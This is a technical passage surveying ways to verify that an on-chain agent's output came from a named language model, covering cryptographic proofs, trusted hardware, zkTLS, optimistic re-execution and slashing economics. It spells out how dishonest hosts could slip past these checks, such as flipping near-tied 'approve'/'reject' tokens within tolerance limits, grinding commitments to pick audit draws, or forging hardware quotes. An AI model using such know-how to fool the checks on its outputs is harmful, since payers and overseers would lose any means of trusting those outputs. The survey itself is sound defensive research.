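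The left side sums over the numbers *a*ᵢ that the host used, and the right side sums over the table entries, with *m*(*v*) counting how often the host used entry *v*. If the table contains 2, 5 and 7 and the host used 5, 5 and 7, both sides equal 2/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 7). If the host used 6, the left side has a term 1/(*Z* − 6) that no table entry can match. Solberg points out that *p* copies of a false value *a* add up to *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is zero modulo *p*, so the check misses the false value. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups, about fifty times *p*, so the system splits them into 103 groups that are each smaller than *p*.

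Verification starts at the output and works back through the model's layers. Each sumcheck ends with a claim about a few blended values. Claims about a layer's inputs become claims about the previous layer's outputs, until they reach the prompt, which the verifier knows. To prove claims about the weights, the host opens randomly chosen pieces of the commitment and shows the hashes that connect them to the fingerprint. The host computes each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be online to pick it, and the host must fix its claims before it knows the number.

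A proof is *succinct* if it is much shorter and quicker to check than the computation, and *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a few more of the encoded weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. The system as built therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

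### What proofs have cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM reduced the proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model to less than fifteen minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single A100 graphics chip and produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkLLM more narrowly, as proving specific components of inference such as the softmax.

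DeepProve itself covers every token of a reply, but for much smaller models. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 86 a minute for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million. Xia, Xu and Wang list both speeds for ordinary server processors. At the slower speed, proving a 500-token text takes almost six minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

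Two systems from November 2026 can prove that an output came from a given model, and they work on models that could plausibly run an agent. Sable does this for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion parameters, on one RTX PRO 6000 chip. Anthropic's FlashProve does it for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for any one token. FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

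| System | Model | What the run covered | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 0.39 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Whole sequence | Server processors | 0.34 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Whole sequence | Server processors | 0.70 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens, the last 16 generated | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 |
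| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, one token checked in each | One H100 | 0.009 |

The rows describe different claims, so the last column is more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking the systems. Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, though part of that comes from a newer chip with 3.5 times as many cores. By default, FlashProve checks only the next token after each window. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than "the model's top choice". That standard might accept a wrong digit if the model ranked it close to the right one, and one wrong digit in a payment can matter a great deal.

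These results make some recent assessments out of date. Xia and colleagues wrote that cryptographic proofs work only for models of up to about a billion parameters, and that no approach gives strong enough guarantees for large language models in high-stakes use. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual overhead at a thousandfold or more and judged full proofs infeasible. But Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, or about 90 times as long as a well-tuned engine running an ordinary 8-bit version. FlashProve took 72 to 94 times the chip time of a standard engine.

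Xia and colleagues also argue that agents need proofs in under a second. Trading agents do, but the owner paying Ash's invoice already waits about 13 minutes for finality, and Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds. Solberg prices that proof at 6.4 cents, less than a tenth of a percent of an 80-dollar payment. A proof for an input of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds and costs 28 cents, so an agent that calls its model ten times with inputs that long needs about 66 minutes of proving on one chip, at $2.80.

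The start-up Attestable reports a speed of 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100 GPU, but this claim needs more support. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, notes that the company labels these results alpha. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the company has not published its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

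### Proving part of the computation

Lim and Yong handled Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, by proving only part of the run. Their method splits the computation into 163 chunks. After the host commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, a random draw selects which chunks it must prove. The host must always prove the first and last chunks, which handle the prompt and the answer. In the recorded run, the host proved those two chunks and three others in 1,259 seconds on a machine with two terabytes of memory.

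If *b* of the *M* chunks in the middle are false and the draw picks *s* of them, the chance of missing every false one is

*q* = (*M* − *b* choose *s*) / (*M* choose *s*)

With *M* = 161, *b* = 1 and *s* = 3, *q* is 158/161, so one audit has a 1.9% chance of catching a single false chunk. Raising that chance to 50% would take 37 independent audits of the same fault, and raising it to 95% would take 160. A contract about to make one irreversible payment gets only one audit. If the draw depends only on the host's own commitments, the host can also keep changing them until it gets a selection it likes. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Lim and Yong therefore call for a random number from an outside source that arrives after the commitments are on record. Their run also used test parameters, and whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs. The result measures the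 cost at this scale but falls well short of proving that the 70B model wrote the answer.

Anchuri and colleagues replace the proof with a spot check. The host commits to all intermediate values, and the verifier follows random paths from an output back to the input, recomputing each value on the way. This takes milliseconds. Their security argument covers a host that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. For other kinds of tampering, they offer only experiments, in which the attacks they tried failed. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values.

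### The proved model and the advertised one

Sable and FlashProve both prove that a whole-number version of a model produced an output, and that version doesn't always write the same text as the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. The loss was smaller on test questions, where accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

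A host therefore has to serve the whole-number version from the start, because it can't serve the ordinary model and attach a proof afterwards. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. To a customer, such a failed check would look like a swapped model, even though the host had done nothing wrong. Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to remove the problem by proving ordinary floating-point replies, including those produced by random sampling. Song reports 450 seconds for a proof with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the zero-knowledge argument for this faster variant is still open.

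The whole-number version can also be much worse than the original model. In an early experiment by Lim and Yong, a conversion tool kept too few bits for some of the intermediate values of TinyLlama, a small model, and the converted model produced nonsense. A sound proof system would still have certified that nonsense as the committed model's output. Anyone who relies on an error rate should measure it on the version that the proofs cover.

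### Checking a proof on a chain

The host generates a proof once, on its own machine, but if a contract checks the proof, every validator has to repeat the check. Checking is slow even for the newest systems. A FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check with 24 processor threads. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 18.8 seconds to check on one core. Neither check would finish within Ethereum's 12-second slot. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, which is still a large share of a slot.

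One remedy is a second, much smaller proof that the first proof passes its check. Solberg has built an early part of this, a hashing circuit, and estimates that the hashing for a 4,096-token proof would add about 5.5 seconds. The other parts, including those that would make the result zero-knowledge, do not exist yet.

In the meantime, a server can check the proof and send the contract a signed message saying it is valid. The contract then verifies only the signature, which takes little computation, but everyone who uses the contract has to trust the server. Using several servers would reduce the risk of relying on one. The checking software is another weak point. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol sound in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in it. According to Help Net Security, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version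 and the running code all agree. The fast verifier intended for everyday use has passed tests against the slow one but has not been proved correct.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, which the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read or change. Such an area is called a trusted execution environment. The evidence comes about as follows:

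1. When the program loads, the chip computes a hash of its code, the *measurement*.
2. The program loads the model's weights and checks them against a known fingerprint.
3. It answers the request and passes a hash of the input and output to the chip.
4. The chip signs the measurement and this hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The signed statement is the *quote*.
5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with that of the published program.

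The attestation quote shows which program ran, and the customer infers from the program's code that the output is faithful. If the program has a flaw that lets the operator alter replies, the quote will still be valid. Large models also need a graphics chip, which must supply its own quote.

This method is much faster than the proofs described above. Xia and colleagues cite a design that ran an image classifier in protected memory in 1.09 times the normal time, compared with at least 41 times for the proofs. It also works with ordinary floating-point models, without converting them to whole numbers. Xia and colleagues call it the most widely adopted approach in industry and mention bAI Fund, a project that runs all of an agent fund's operations this way. AI laboratories have their own reason to be interested in it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents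 it as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

Hardware attestation requires trust in the manufacturer and in the physical security of the chip. In autumn 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on trusted hardware from Intel and AMD. They placed a cheap device between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so the researchers could infer secrets from the repetitions. In some of the attacks, they recovered keys that sign quotes, which an attacker can use to produce a valid quote for a program that never ran in protected memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist this kind of attack by someone with physical access. Nvidia's stated threat model for the H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks,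 as noze points out.

That exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents out machines in a guarded data centre and mainly fears intruders on the network. It is less reasonable for an agent on a blockchain, where the quote is often meant to reassure strangers about an operator who may keep the machine at home and could gain from a forged quote. The quote is much more convincing if the machine is held by someone with no stake in the agent's transactions, but a normal quote doesn't show who holds it.

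### Evidence from a closed model's server

Many agents connect over the internet to models whose weights are secret. FlashProve hides the weights, so a laboratory could in principle use it for such a model, but doing so would reveal the model's architecture. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no integration into its commercial services and labels the code an unmaintained research artefact. For now, the main option is evidence that the laboratory's server sent a particular reply.

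The simplest attestation would be for the laboratory to sign each request and reply with its own key, which a contract can verify cheaply. But this needs the laboratory's cooperation.

The alternative uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A saved TLS conversation doesn't prove to outsiders what the server sent, because the client and server share session keys and the client could have written and encrypted the reply itself. zkTLS systems therefore add a third party, the attestor. In one design, the client has only part of the key until the reply has arrived. In another, the traffic passes through the attestor, which records the encrypted reply, and the client later proves what that record decrypts to. The client can keep passwords and other private data hidden.

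Primus Labs' *Verifiable AI Agent Execution* proposes such proofs for agents. Primus Labs develops the technique and so has an interest in it. Nearly everything an agent does is a call to some server, so the agent can attach a proof to each call. These proofs can show, for example, that the agent consulted a price service before trading and that it asked a language model for the decision. A contract or a separate service checks that every required step happened in the right order. The system accepts the agent's final output as trustworthy only after all the proofs have passed.

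"Trustworthy" claims too much, even if every proof is sound. The evidence guards against an operator who invents a reply or types it in person. It leaves these things to trust:

- The attestor must not collude with the agent's operator, because together they could forge a conversation.
- The laboratory must run the model it names. The model's name in a reply is only text that the server sent, and the evidence would look the same after a silent replacement.
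- The operator must not ask the same question many times and submit only the reply it likes.
- The hidden parts of the request must be harmless. If the operator may conceal the instructions to the model, they could dictate the answer.

An owner who picks a closed model already relies on the company that made it, so having to trust that company may be acceptable. But when a contract holds other people's money, those people may never have agreed to rely on the company.

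### Where the input came from

The same methods can show where an agent's data came from, which closes off an important route for manipulation. A TLS proof can show that a bank's website reported a certain balance, or that an exchange quoted a certain price. If Ash signed its invoices, the agent could reject one that a stranger had written in Ash's name.

The evidence must show that the model received the authenticated data. Otherwise an operator can prove that an exchange quoted 2,000 dollars for an ETH, then give the model a figure of 200, and both proofs will be valid. A contract prevents this by checking that the authenticated data appears, unchanged, in the input *x* of the proof of inference. A separate check is needed to confirm that the data is recent, because yesterday's price would also pass as authentic.

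Proof of origin cannot show that an input is complete. When Lobstar Wilde bought its tokens, its input was genuine but left out the tokens already in the wallet. Proof of origin also cannot show that the source is right. If Ash signs an invoice for 800 dollars by mistake, the signature is still valid.

These checks also don't catch a misplaced decimal point. If Ash's signed invoice asks for 80 dollars and the committed model writes 800, the signature, the link to the input and the proof of inference are all valid. The owner can later use them to rule out a forged invoice and a swapped model, and conclude that the model misread a genuine document. Catching the error before the payment requires a check that compares the 800 with the amount on the invoice.

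## Checking an output by running the model again

A proof of inference takes the host dozens of times as much work as the original run, even when nobody doubts the output. *Optimistic verification* avoids most of this work. The host posts an output along with a deposit, and the output stands unless someone runs the model again and disputes it within a fixed period, the *challenge window*. A host that loses a dispute loses money from its deposit. Any payment that depends on the output has to wait until the window closes, because a successful dispute could not reverse a payment already made.

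The idea comes from systems such as Arbitrum, which process transactions outside Ethereum. They post the results and the transaction data to Ethereum so that anyone can recompute a result and dispute it. opML, short for optimistic machine learning, applied the idea to models in 2024 and gave the approach its name. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) also lists an older system of this kind, Agatha, from 2021. In both opML and Agatha, the two sides of a dispute narrow their disagreement to a small part of the computation, which a contract then settles.

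An output that gets through the challenge window may be faithful, or it may never have been checked. Whether the deposit gives hosts enough reason to be honest is a separate, economic question. These disputes also concern only what the model produced. If the named model reads Ash's invoice for 80 dollars and writes 800, every honest re-run will also write 800, and no challenger can win. Disputes about the facts need outside evidence and different judges.

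### Why honest runs can differ

Running the model again settles a dispute easily only if two honest runs give the same output. Often they do not, because rounding makes the result depend on the order in which numbers are added, and that order can change with the number of requests a server handles in one batch.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes of differences between runs: the type of chip, the software version and the way several chips share one model. In models that send each token through only a few of their many parts, other customers' requests can also affect which parts process a token. The paper cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though the software always took the most probable token.

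A contract that punished every mismatch would therefore punish honest hosts. To avoid this, EigenAI removes the differences and TAO sets limits on them.

### EigenAI: the same bytes every time

EigenAI is a service by Eigen Labs. It relies on EigenLayer, which lets people who have staked ETH pledge the same stake to other services. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe how an output passes through the system:

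1. The customer signs a request that fixes everything that could affect the result, including the software package, the type of graphics chip, the driver version, the rule for choosing tokens and the random seed.
2. The operator runs the model and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output. It encrypts both texts and publishes them with the receipt on EigenDA, a storage network, so that the evidence stays available.
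3. The challenge window opens. Anyone can ask a few verifiers for a light audit, which carries no penalty, or file a full challenge.
4. After a full challenge, the protocol draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by stake. Each one starts the approved software in protected memory and proves this to a group of key holders, who release their shares of the decryption key.
5. Each verifier decrypts the request, runs the model again, and votes yes if its output matches the operator's byte for byte.
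6. If at least two-thirds vote yes, the output stands. Otherwise the operator loses stake, and the output that most of the committee obtained replaces the original.

The two-thirds rule makes it easier to punish an honest operator than to pass a false output. On a committee of nine, six false yes votes are needed to pass a false output, while four false no votes are enough to slash an honest operator. With five yes votes and four no votes, the rule as written slashes the operator and then confirms its output, because the majority obtained the same output. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two-thirds of the verifiers' stake is honest, but a committee can contain a larger dishonest share than the whole network. A single honest re-run is enough to detect fraud, as they write, but punishing the operator takes four no votes out of nine.

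Eigen Labs' own tests support the claim of identical output. In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips, every result matched, and changing the batch size by 20% made no difference. The fixed software made answers take 1.8% longer. But no result matched between an H100 and an older A100. The comparison covered the model's internal scores as well as its text, and the scores differed by only about one part in ten million, so many of the texts may have been the same. A byte-for-byte vote is still impossible across chip types, so every verifier needs the chip type named in the request.

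Hardware faults are another risk. During testing, Eigen Labs found differences caused by faulty memory, and operators now have to turn on error correction. An uncorrected fault could cost an honest operator its stake.

The protocol also assumes that EigenDA keeps the records, that too few key holders collude to rebuild the key, and that the verifiers' protected memory is secure. The physical attacks on trusted hardware described earlier would mainly threaten privacy here, since someone who forged a hardware quote could obtain the key and read customers' requests. Agents are harder to check because they look up information as they work. A verifier can repeat a payment agent's run, for example, only if it has the same balances and prices the agent received. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of these lookups to the receipts.

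### TAO: limits on how far runs may differ

TAO allows hosts to use different chips and checks whether their intermediate results are close enough. It treats a model as a sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications, and gives each operator two limits.

In 32-bit arithmetic, one rounding changes a number by at most a fraction *u* = 2⁻²⁴ of its size. The theoretical limit on the error in a sum with *k* additions is therefore about *k* · *u* times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. If the rounding errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, a tighter limit of about 4 · √*k* · *u* holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 additions, the first limit is 0.024% and the second is 0.0015%.

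Yao and colleagues set the empirical limits by running 50 inputs per model on different graphics chips, recording how far each operator's results differed between any two chips, and tripling the largest differences. For the two language models they measured, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. A new chip or software library may require new measurements, because an honest host using it could otherwise exceed the limits.

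Suppose a model has 4,096 operators and a dishonest host has altered the result of operator 2,900. A challenger runs the model, finds that its output differs too much from the host's, and pays a deposit to open a dispute. In each round, the host divides the disputed sequence of operators into eight pieces. It posts hashes of each piece's inputs and outputs, with proofs that the pieces belong to the committed model. The challenger runs the pieces and names the first one whose results differ from the host's by more than the empirical limits.

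| Round | Disputed operators | Operators per piece | First piece outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4,096 | 512 | 2,561–3,072 |
| 2 | 2,561–3,072 | 64 | 2,881–2,944 |
| 3 | 2,881–2,944 | 8 | 2,897–2,904 |
| 4 | 2,897–2,904 | 1 | 2,900 |

The challenger names the first bad piece and thereby accepts everything before it. After four rounds the two sides agree on the input to operator 2,900 and disagree only about its output. Halving the stretch each time would take twelve rounds. The contract stores the hashes and enforces the deadlines, but never runs the model. A side that misses a deadline loses.

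The challenger then computes operator 2,900 again. If the host's result lies outside the theoretical limit, the challenger demands a proof that it lies inside. The host cannot produce one, so it loses its deposit. If the result is inside the theoretical limit but outside the empirical one, a small committee runs the operator and decides by majority. Its members need much less computing power than the host because they run one operator rather than the whole model. Unlike the theoretical check, the committee's vote depends on an honest majority.

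Each token in a reply takes a full pass through the model. Yao and colleagues propose first searching for the earliest wrong token in the same way. For a 512-token reply, splitting the tokens into eight parts each round would add three rounds.

### Attacks and costs

To test the limits, Yao and colleagues attacked an image classifier, ResNet-152, and two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. The simulated attacker knew all the limits. It tried to steer the output towards a chosen wrong answer by making small changes to the intermediate results throughout the model, keeping each change within its limit.

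Under the empirical limits, the attack never succeeded in 1,250 attempts, even after the team made them three times looser. Under the tighter, probabilistic version of the theoretical limits, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. Under the worst-case version, it succeeded in up to 12.6% on Qwen3-8B and 58.6% on BERT-large. The system raised no disputes over 1,000 honest inputs, so the empirical limits were loose enough to allow ordinary rounding.

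The limits came from tests on four chips (the A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 6000), all using 32-bit arithmetic. Many hosts serve language models in 16 bits or fewer, where rounding errors are much larger. Those hosts would need new limits, and the attack results may not apply to them.

TAO added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B. The increase comes from software settings that reduce random variation, and it does not include the work of anyone who re-runs the model to check it. Once a dispute starts, the challenger does between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of a normal run. This range includes results for a fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion.

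Ethereum's fees are a bigger obstacle for small payments. Posting an output takes about 226,000 units of gas, eleven times as much as a simple transfer, and a dispute takes about two million. At the earlier example's price of 200 gwei per unit, and with ETH at $2,000, posting costs 0.045 ETH, or $90, which is more than Ash's invoice. Gas prices vary widely, though, and the protocol could keep its records on a cheaper chain or on a trusted server.

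### When two answers are nearly tied

Tolerance works well for numbers, but an action is a choice between separate options. Suppose an agent's model must answer "approve" or "reject" before a payment, and the software takes the token with the higher score. On the host's chip, "approve" scores 12.300004 and "reject" 12.300001. On the challenger's chip, the scores shift by a few millionths and "reject" scores higher. Every operator is within its limits, so the challenger finds nothing to dispute, and TAO would accept either run as faithful even though only one sends the money.

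Honest runs will rarely produce a tie this close. A dishonest host has more room to change the chosen token, but the attack tests barely measure this because they did not target near-ties. The attacker aimed for random tokens from the whole vocabulary, most of them absurd as a next word. Judging from the averages in the paper, even the closest fifth of these targets trailed the model's choice by roughly 18 points. On Qwen3-8B, the changes that the empirical limits allowed moved the gap by only about 0.8 points, which is far too little to overcome 18 points but would be enough to overcome half a point.

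At a temperature of 1, if "approve" and "reject" are the only realistic options, a lead of 0.8 points for "approve" means probabilities of 69% and 31%. A dishonest host might therefore reverse the decision without breaking any limit, even when one option is fairly clearly more likely. Nobody has reported testing this, and the 0.8 comes from attacks on distant tokens, so the real margin for near-ties may be different.

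Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance, such as alphabetical order or a choice based on a hash of public data. Alphabetical order would approve every near-tied payment, because "approve" comes first. A hash favors neither answer, but it leaves the payment to chance. Either rule also has to define a near-tie, such as a gap below 0.01. Two honest machines may then measure gaps of 0.0099 and 0.0101, so only the first will apply the rule.

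It would be safer to approve a payment only if "approve" leads "reject" by a clear margin, say two points. Different machines could still give different decisions when the lead is almost exactly two points, but "approve" would be clearly ahead on both. If permitted changes move the gap by about 0.8 points, they cannot trigger a payment when the model scores "reject" higher. However, the agent would hold back some payments it should have made.

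EigenAI avoids this ambiguity because every honest run on the named chip gives the same answer. But the same model might give the opposite answer on another type of chip. If the model scores approving and rejecting a payment almost equally, the customer's choice of chip could determine whether the money moves.

### Checking the finished text

DiFR looks at the tokens instead of the operators. The verifier takes the host's finished text and runs the model over it once, which gives the scores at every position. If the host sampled at random, the verifier uses the same seed and adds the same random numbers to the scores. Each token then gets a mark:

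δ = (score of the verifier's top token) − (score of the host's token)

δ is zero if both sides chose the same token, as they did for over 98% of tokens. In the near-tie above, δ is a few millionths. If the host writes "approve" where "reject" leads by five points, δ is 5.

DiFR thus treats a near-tied swap as harmless rounding, whatever the swap does to the payment. It also bases its verdict on many tokens, because the small traces a compressed model leaves throughout a text add up. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the marks separated honest runs from runs of a compressed model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the result was 0.53 with one token and 0.999 with 300.

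If a host runs the right model but changes only the decisive word, the verifier has a single mismatch to find. A mismatch with a score of 5 raises the average over 300 tokens by less than 0.02. With this model, honest runs on an A100 had an average score of about that size when the verifier used a newer H200, so a small rise in the average could come from either tampering or a difference in hardware.

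A contract that acts on one word should therefore check the mark of that word. How strict the check can be depends on the model and the hardware. Leaving aside tokens that the sampling rules had excluded, one honest token in a thousand had a mark above 4.0 when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200. That threshold fell to 0.01 when both used H200s. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.12 with either hardware pairing. A cut-off of 1 would rarely flag an honest host's tokens for Llama, or for Qwen when both sides used H200s, but it would also let through any swapped token with a mark below 1.

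Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to those of the standard 16-bit model. Three companies had clearly higher marks, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A high mark shows that a host ran something different from the reference, but the host may not have intended to cheat.

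The paper's second method needs far fewer tokens because the host also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values. Two tokens were enough to detect the compressed model. This method has a serious gap when used to check actions, because a host can write "approve" itself, run the right model over the finished text, and send valid internal values.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of check. Its verifiers also run the model over the finished text and allow small differences in its internal values. When Qwen2.5-7B ran on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, 1,240 of 3,584 values were identical and nearly all the others were close. When the host used a compressed version, only 29 were identical. But VeriLLM also requires the verifier's top token to match the reported one exactly. In the near-tie, an honest host could pass the check on internal values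 and fail the one on the token. It could then appeal to a larger committee, and the outcome might depend on which chips the members owned.

Verifiers may be tempted to vote yes without doing any work. To prevent this, VeriLLM makes each verifier commit to its internal values and its verdict before it learns which values it will have to reveal. If a fraction α of a lazy verifier's values are wrong, the chance that *n* random samples miss all of them is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. With a quarter of the values wrong, 28 samples bring that chance below one in a thousand.

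Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% of the computing time of inference. Verification is faster because a model generates tokens one at a time and leaves much of the chip idle, while a verifier can process the whole text at once, but the size of the saving is less certain. The paper's formula divides the length of the prompt by the length of the whole text, which gives 1% only if the prompt makes up 1% of the text. For the paper's own timing test, with 512 tokens of prompt and 128 of output, the formula gives 80%. The verifier's pass in that test took 33 milliseconds out of about 1,370, or 2.4%, and the paper elsewhere gives 0.78%. Karvonen and colleagues cite a smaller advantage, with whole-text processing three to five times as fast as generation, which would put verification at 20% to 33% of inference time. Part of the gap may come from how busy the server is,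 since a server that generates text for many customers at once leaves less of its chip idle. All these figures are for one verifier, and using a committee multiplies them.

The fees are low by comparison. VeriLLM's two transactions use 242,000 units of gas, about as much as posting an output in TAO. But Wang and colleagues put the cost of a verification at 0.4 cents on a cheaper chain that settles on Ethereum.

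### Models with closed weights

A challenger needs the model's weights to run it again. If a laboratory keeps them secret, outsiders cannot use any of these methods.

Sending the same prompt to the laboratory's server again is a poor way to check an output. The two replies may differ for ordinary reasons, such as how the server batches requests, and the customer can't see the intermediate results that would show whether the difference is harmless. Matching replies also prove little, because if the laboratory has quietly replaced the model, both replies come from the replacement.

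The laboratory can use DiFR to check its own servers. Yao and colleagues also suggest that approved verifiers could re-run a closed model under contract or regulation. This might be enough for an owner who already trusts the laboratory and wants protection against its mistakes. But a contract that holds strangers' money would depend on the few parties with access to the weights, because nobody else could tell whether to challenge an output.

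## How much a financial penalty can secure

In an optimistic system nobody re-runs most outputs, so the operator's deposit has to discourage cheating on all of them. The standard calculation considers an operator who could save money on a query by running a smaller model than the customer paid for. Let Δ be the gain from cheating once, *c* the probability that a verifier re-runs the query, *S* the operator's stake, and α the share of the stake that the operator loses if the re-run exposes the cheat. Cheating brings in Δ and costs *c*α*S* on average, so honesty pays at least as well if

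*c*α*S* ≥ Δ

If *c* is 1% and α is 20%, the average penalty for cheating once is 0.2% of the stake. If using the smaller model saves one cent, the stake has to be at least $5.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, write that protocols use this test, often without stating it. The test assumes that the operator is rational and stands to lose its own money, that the audit is correct and the auditor honest, that the operator gains no more from cheating than the computing cost it saves, and that it makes the decision only once.

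The assumption about the operator fails if an intruder takes over its machine. The intruder is risking somebody else's deposit, so a larger deposit doesn't deter the attack.

### Audits that punish honest operators

With the limits Wang and colleagues chose for VeriLLM, the check caught 99.85% of cheats but also flagged 1.9% of honest runs. The false alarms affect the calculation much more than the missed cheats do. Suppose a protocol used the rates above and slashed operators after a single failed check of this kind. An honest operator who answered 10,000 queries would face about 100 audits and two false alarms, and would lose about a third of its stake on average. If each false alarm took the whole stake, the operator would have only a 15% chance of keeping it.

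VeriLLM uses a committee and allows an appeal, which should help prevent false alarms unless the members' hardware all produces the same discrepancy. Shang and colleagues give false alarms as one reason protocols take only part of the stake. EigenAI has less need to limit the penalty, since its repeated runs on the same type of chip matched every time.

### Cheating again and again

Partial slashing becomes a weaker deterrent if the operator cheats repeatedly. A 20% slash takes $1 from a $5 stake, so the next slash takes only 80 cents from the remaining $4, while the operator still saves one cent per query by using the smaller model.

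Shang and colleagues work out what this does over many rounds. They weight each round by a factor δ, which is mostly the probability that the operator is still taking part one round later. If the operator cheats every time, its expected stake after *t* rounds is *S*(1 − *c*α)ᵗ. The weighted totals are

savings: Δ/(1 − δ)

penalties: *c*α*S*/(1 − δ(1 − *c*α))

Honesty can be the best strategy only if the penalties are at least as large as the savings, which rearranges to

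*c*α*S* ≥ Δ(1 + δ*c*α/(1 − δ))

At δ = 0.95 and the same audit and slashing rates, the bracket is 1.038, so the $5 stake has to rise to $5.19. Dividing both sides by *c*α shows where the extra 19 cents come from:

*S* ≥ Δ/(*c*α) + Δ · δ/(1 − δ)

The first term is the one-round stake, and the second is the weighted value of all later savings. An operator can't lose more than its stake, however often it cheats, but the savings continue for as long as it stays in business.

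If an operator caught cheating loses its whole stake and can no longer participate, the one-round condition is enough. In this model, it would also be enough if operators had to top up their stake after every slash, because the penalty would then stay the same.

The paper estimates how much more an operator would earn by always cheating than by staying honest, at δ = 0.95. It gives 5.4% to 8.2% for EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% for VeriLLM, and 1.5% to 2.5% for Sertn, another service that relies on EigenLayer stake. The estimates treat one day as one round and take Δ from the price difference between the promised model and a cheaper one, between 15% and 40% of the fee for a query. They are weak evidence about the real services, for several reasons:

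- They assume that each operator's stake is exactly the one-round minimum. Elsewhere the paper puts actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee, while 129.8 times would be enough for a service like EigenAI.
- The inputs printed for Sertn give 0.14% to 0.24% in the paper's own formula, a tenth of the stated result.
- The paper attributes its audit and slashing rates for EigenAI to the project's white paper. Alves and colleagues give no such rates there and leave them to a governance vote.
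- VeriLLM assigns verifiers to every task, and its example fines are fixed amounts. A rejected operator loses 2 units each time, so the fine doesn't shrink with the stake.

The choice of one day as a round matters even more. Shang and colleagues say that an operator may answer between 10,000 and a million queries before it leaves. At 1,000 queries a day and the same daily δ, the later savings in the one-cent example are worth about $195 instead of 19 cents, and the required stake is about $200. That stake is 5,000 times a four-cent fee, in the middle of the range of actual stakes, so some operators would pass the test and others would fail.

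But a busy operator who cheats on every query won't last long if the protocol expels operators whose stake runs low. At ten audits a day, eleven slashes would take more than 90% of the stake in about a day, and expulsion would end the operator's income. Shang and colleagues argue that expulsion makes little difference, but they calculate that expulsion takes 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. That would be years at one round a day, but an operator who answers 1,000 queries a day would get there in days if each query is a round. Expulsion looks like an easy remedy for busy operators, provided they can't easily return under a new name.

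The paper's remedy is to audit operators more often when their outputs look suspicious, slash a larger share of the stake of those with a bad record, and keep part of the stake open to slashing for 200 rounds after an operator asks to withdraw. In a simulation with a basic slash of 20%, the most profitable steady cheating strategy still earned 2.9% more than honesty, but this advantage disappeared when the basic slash was 30%.

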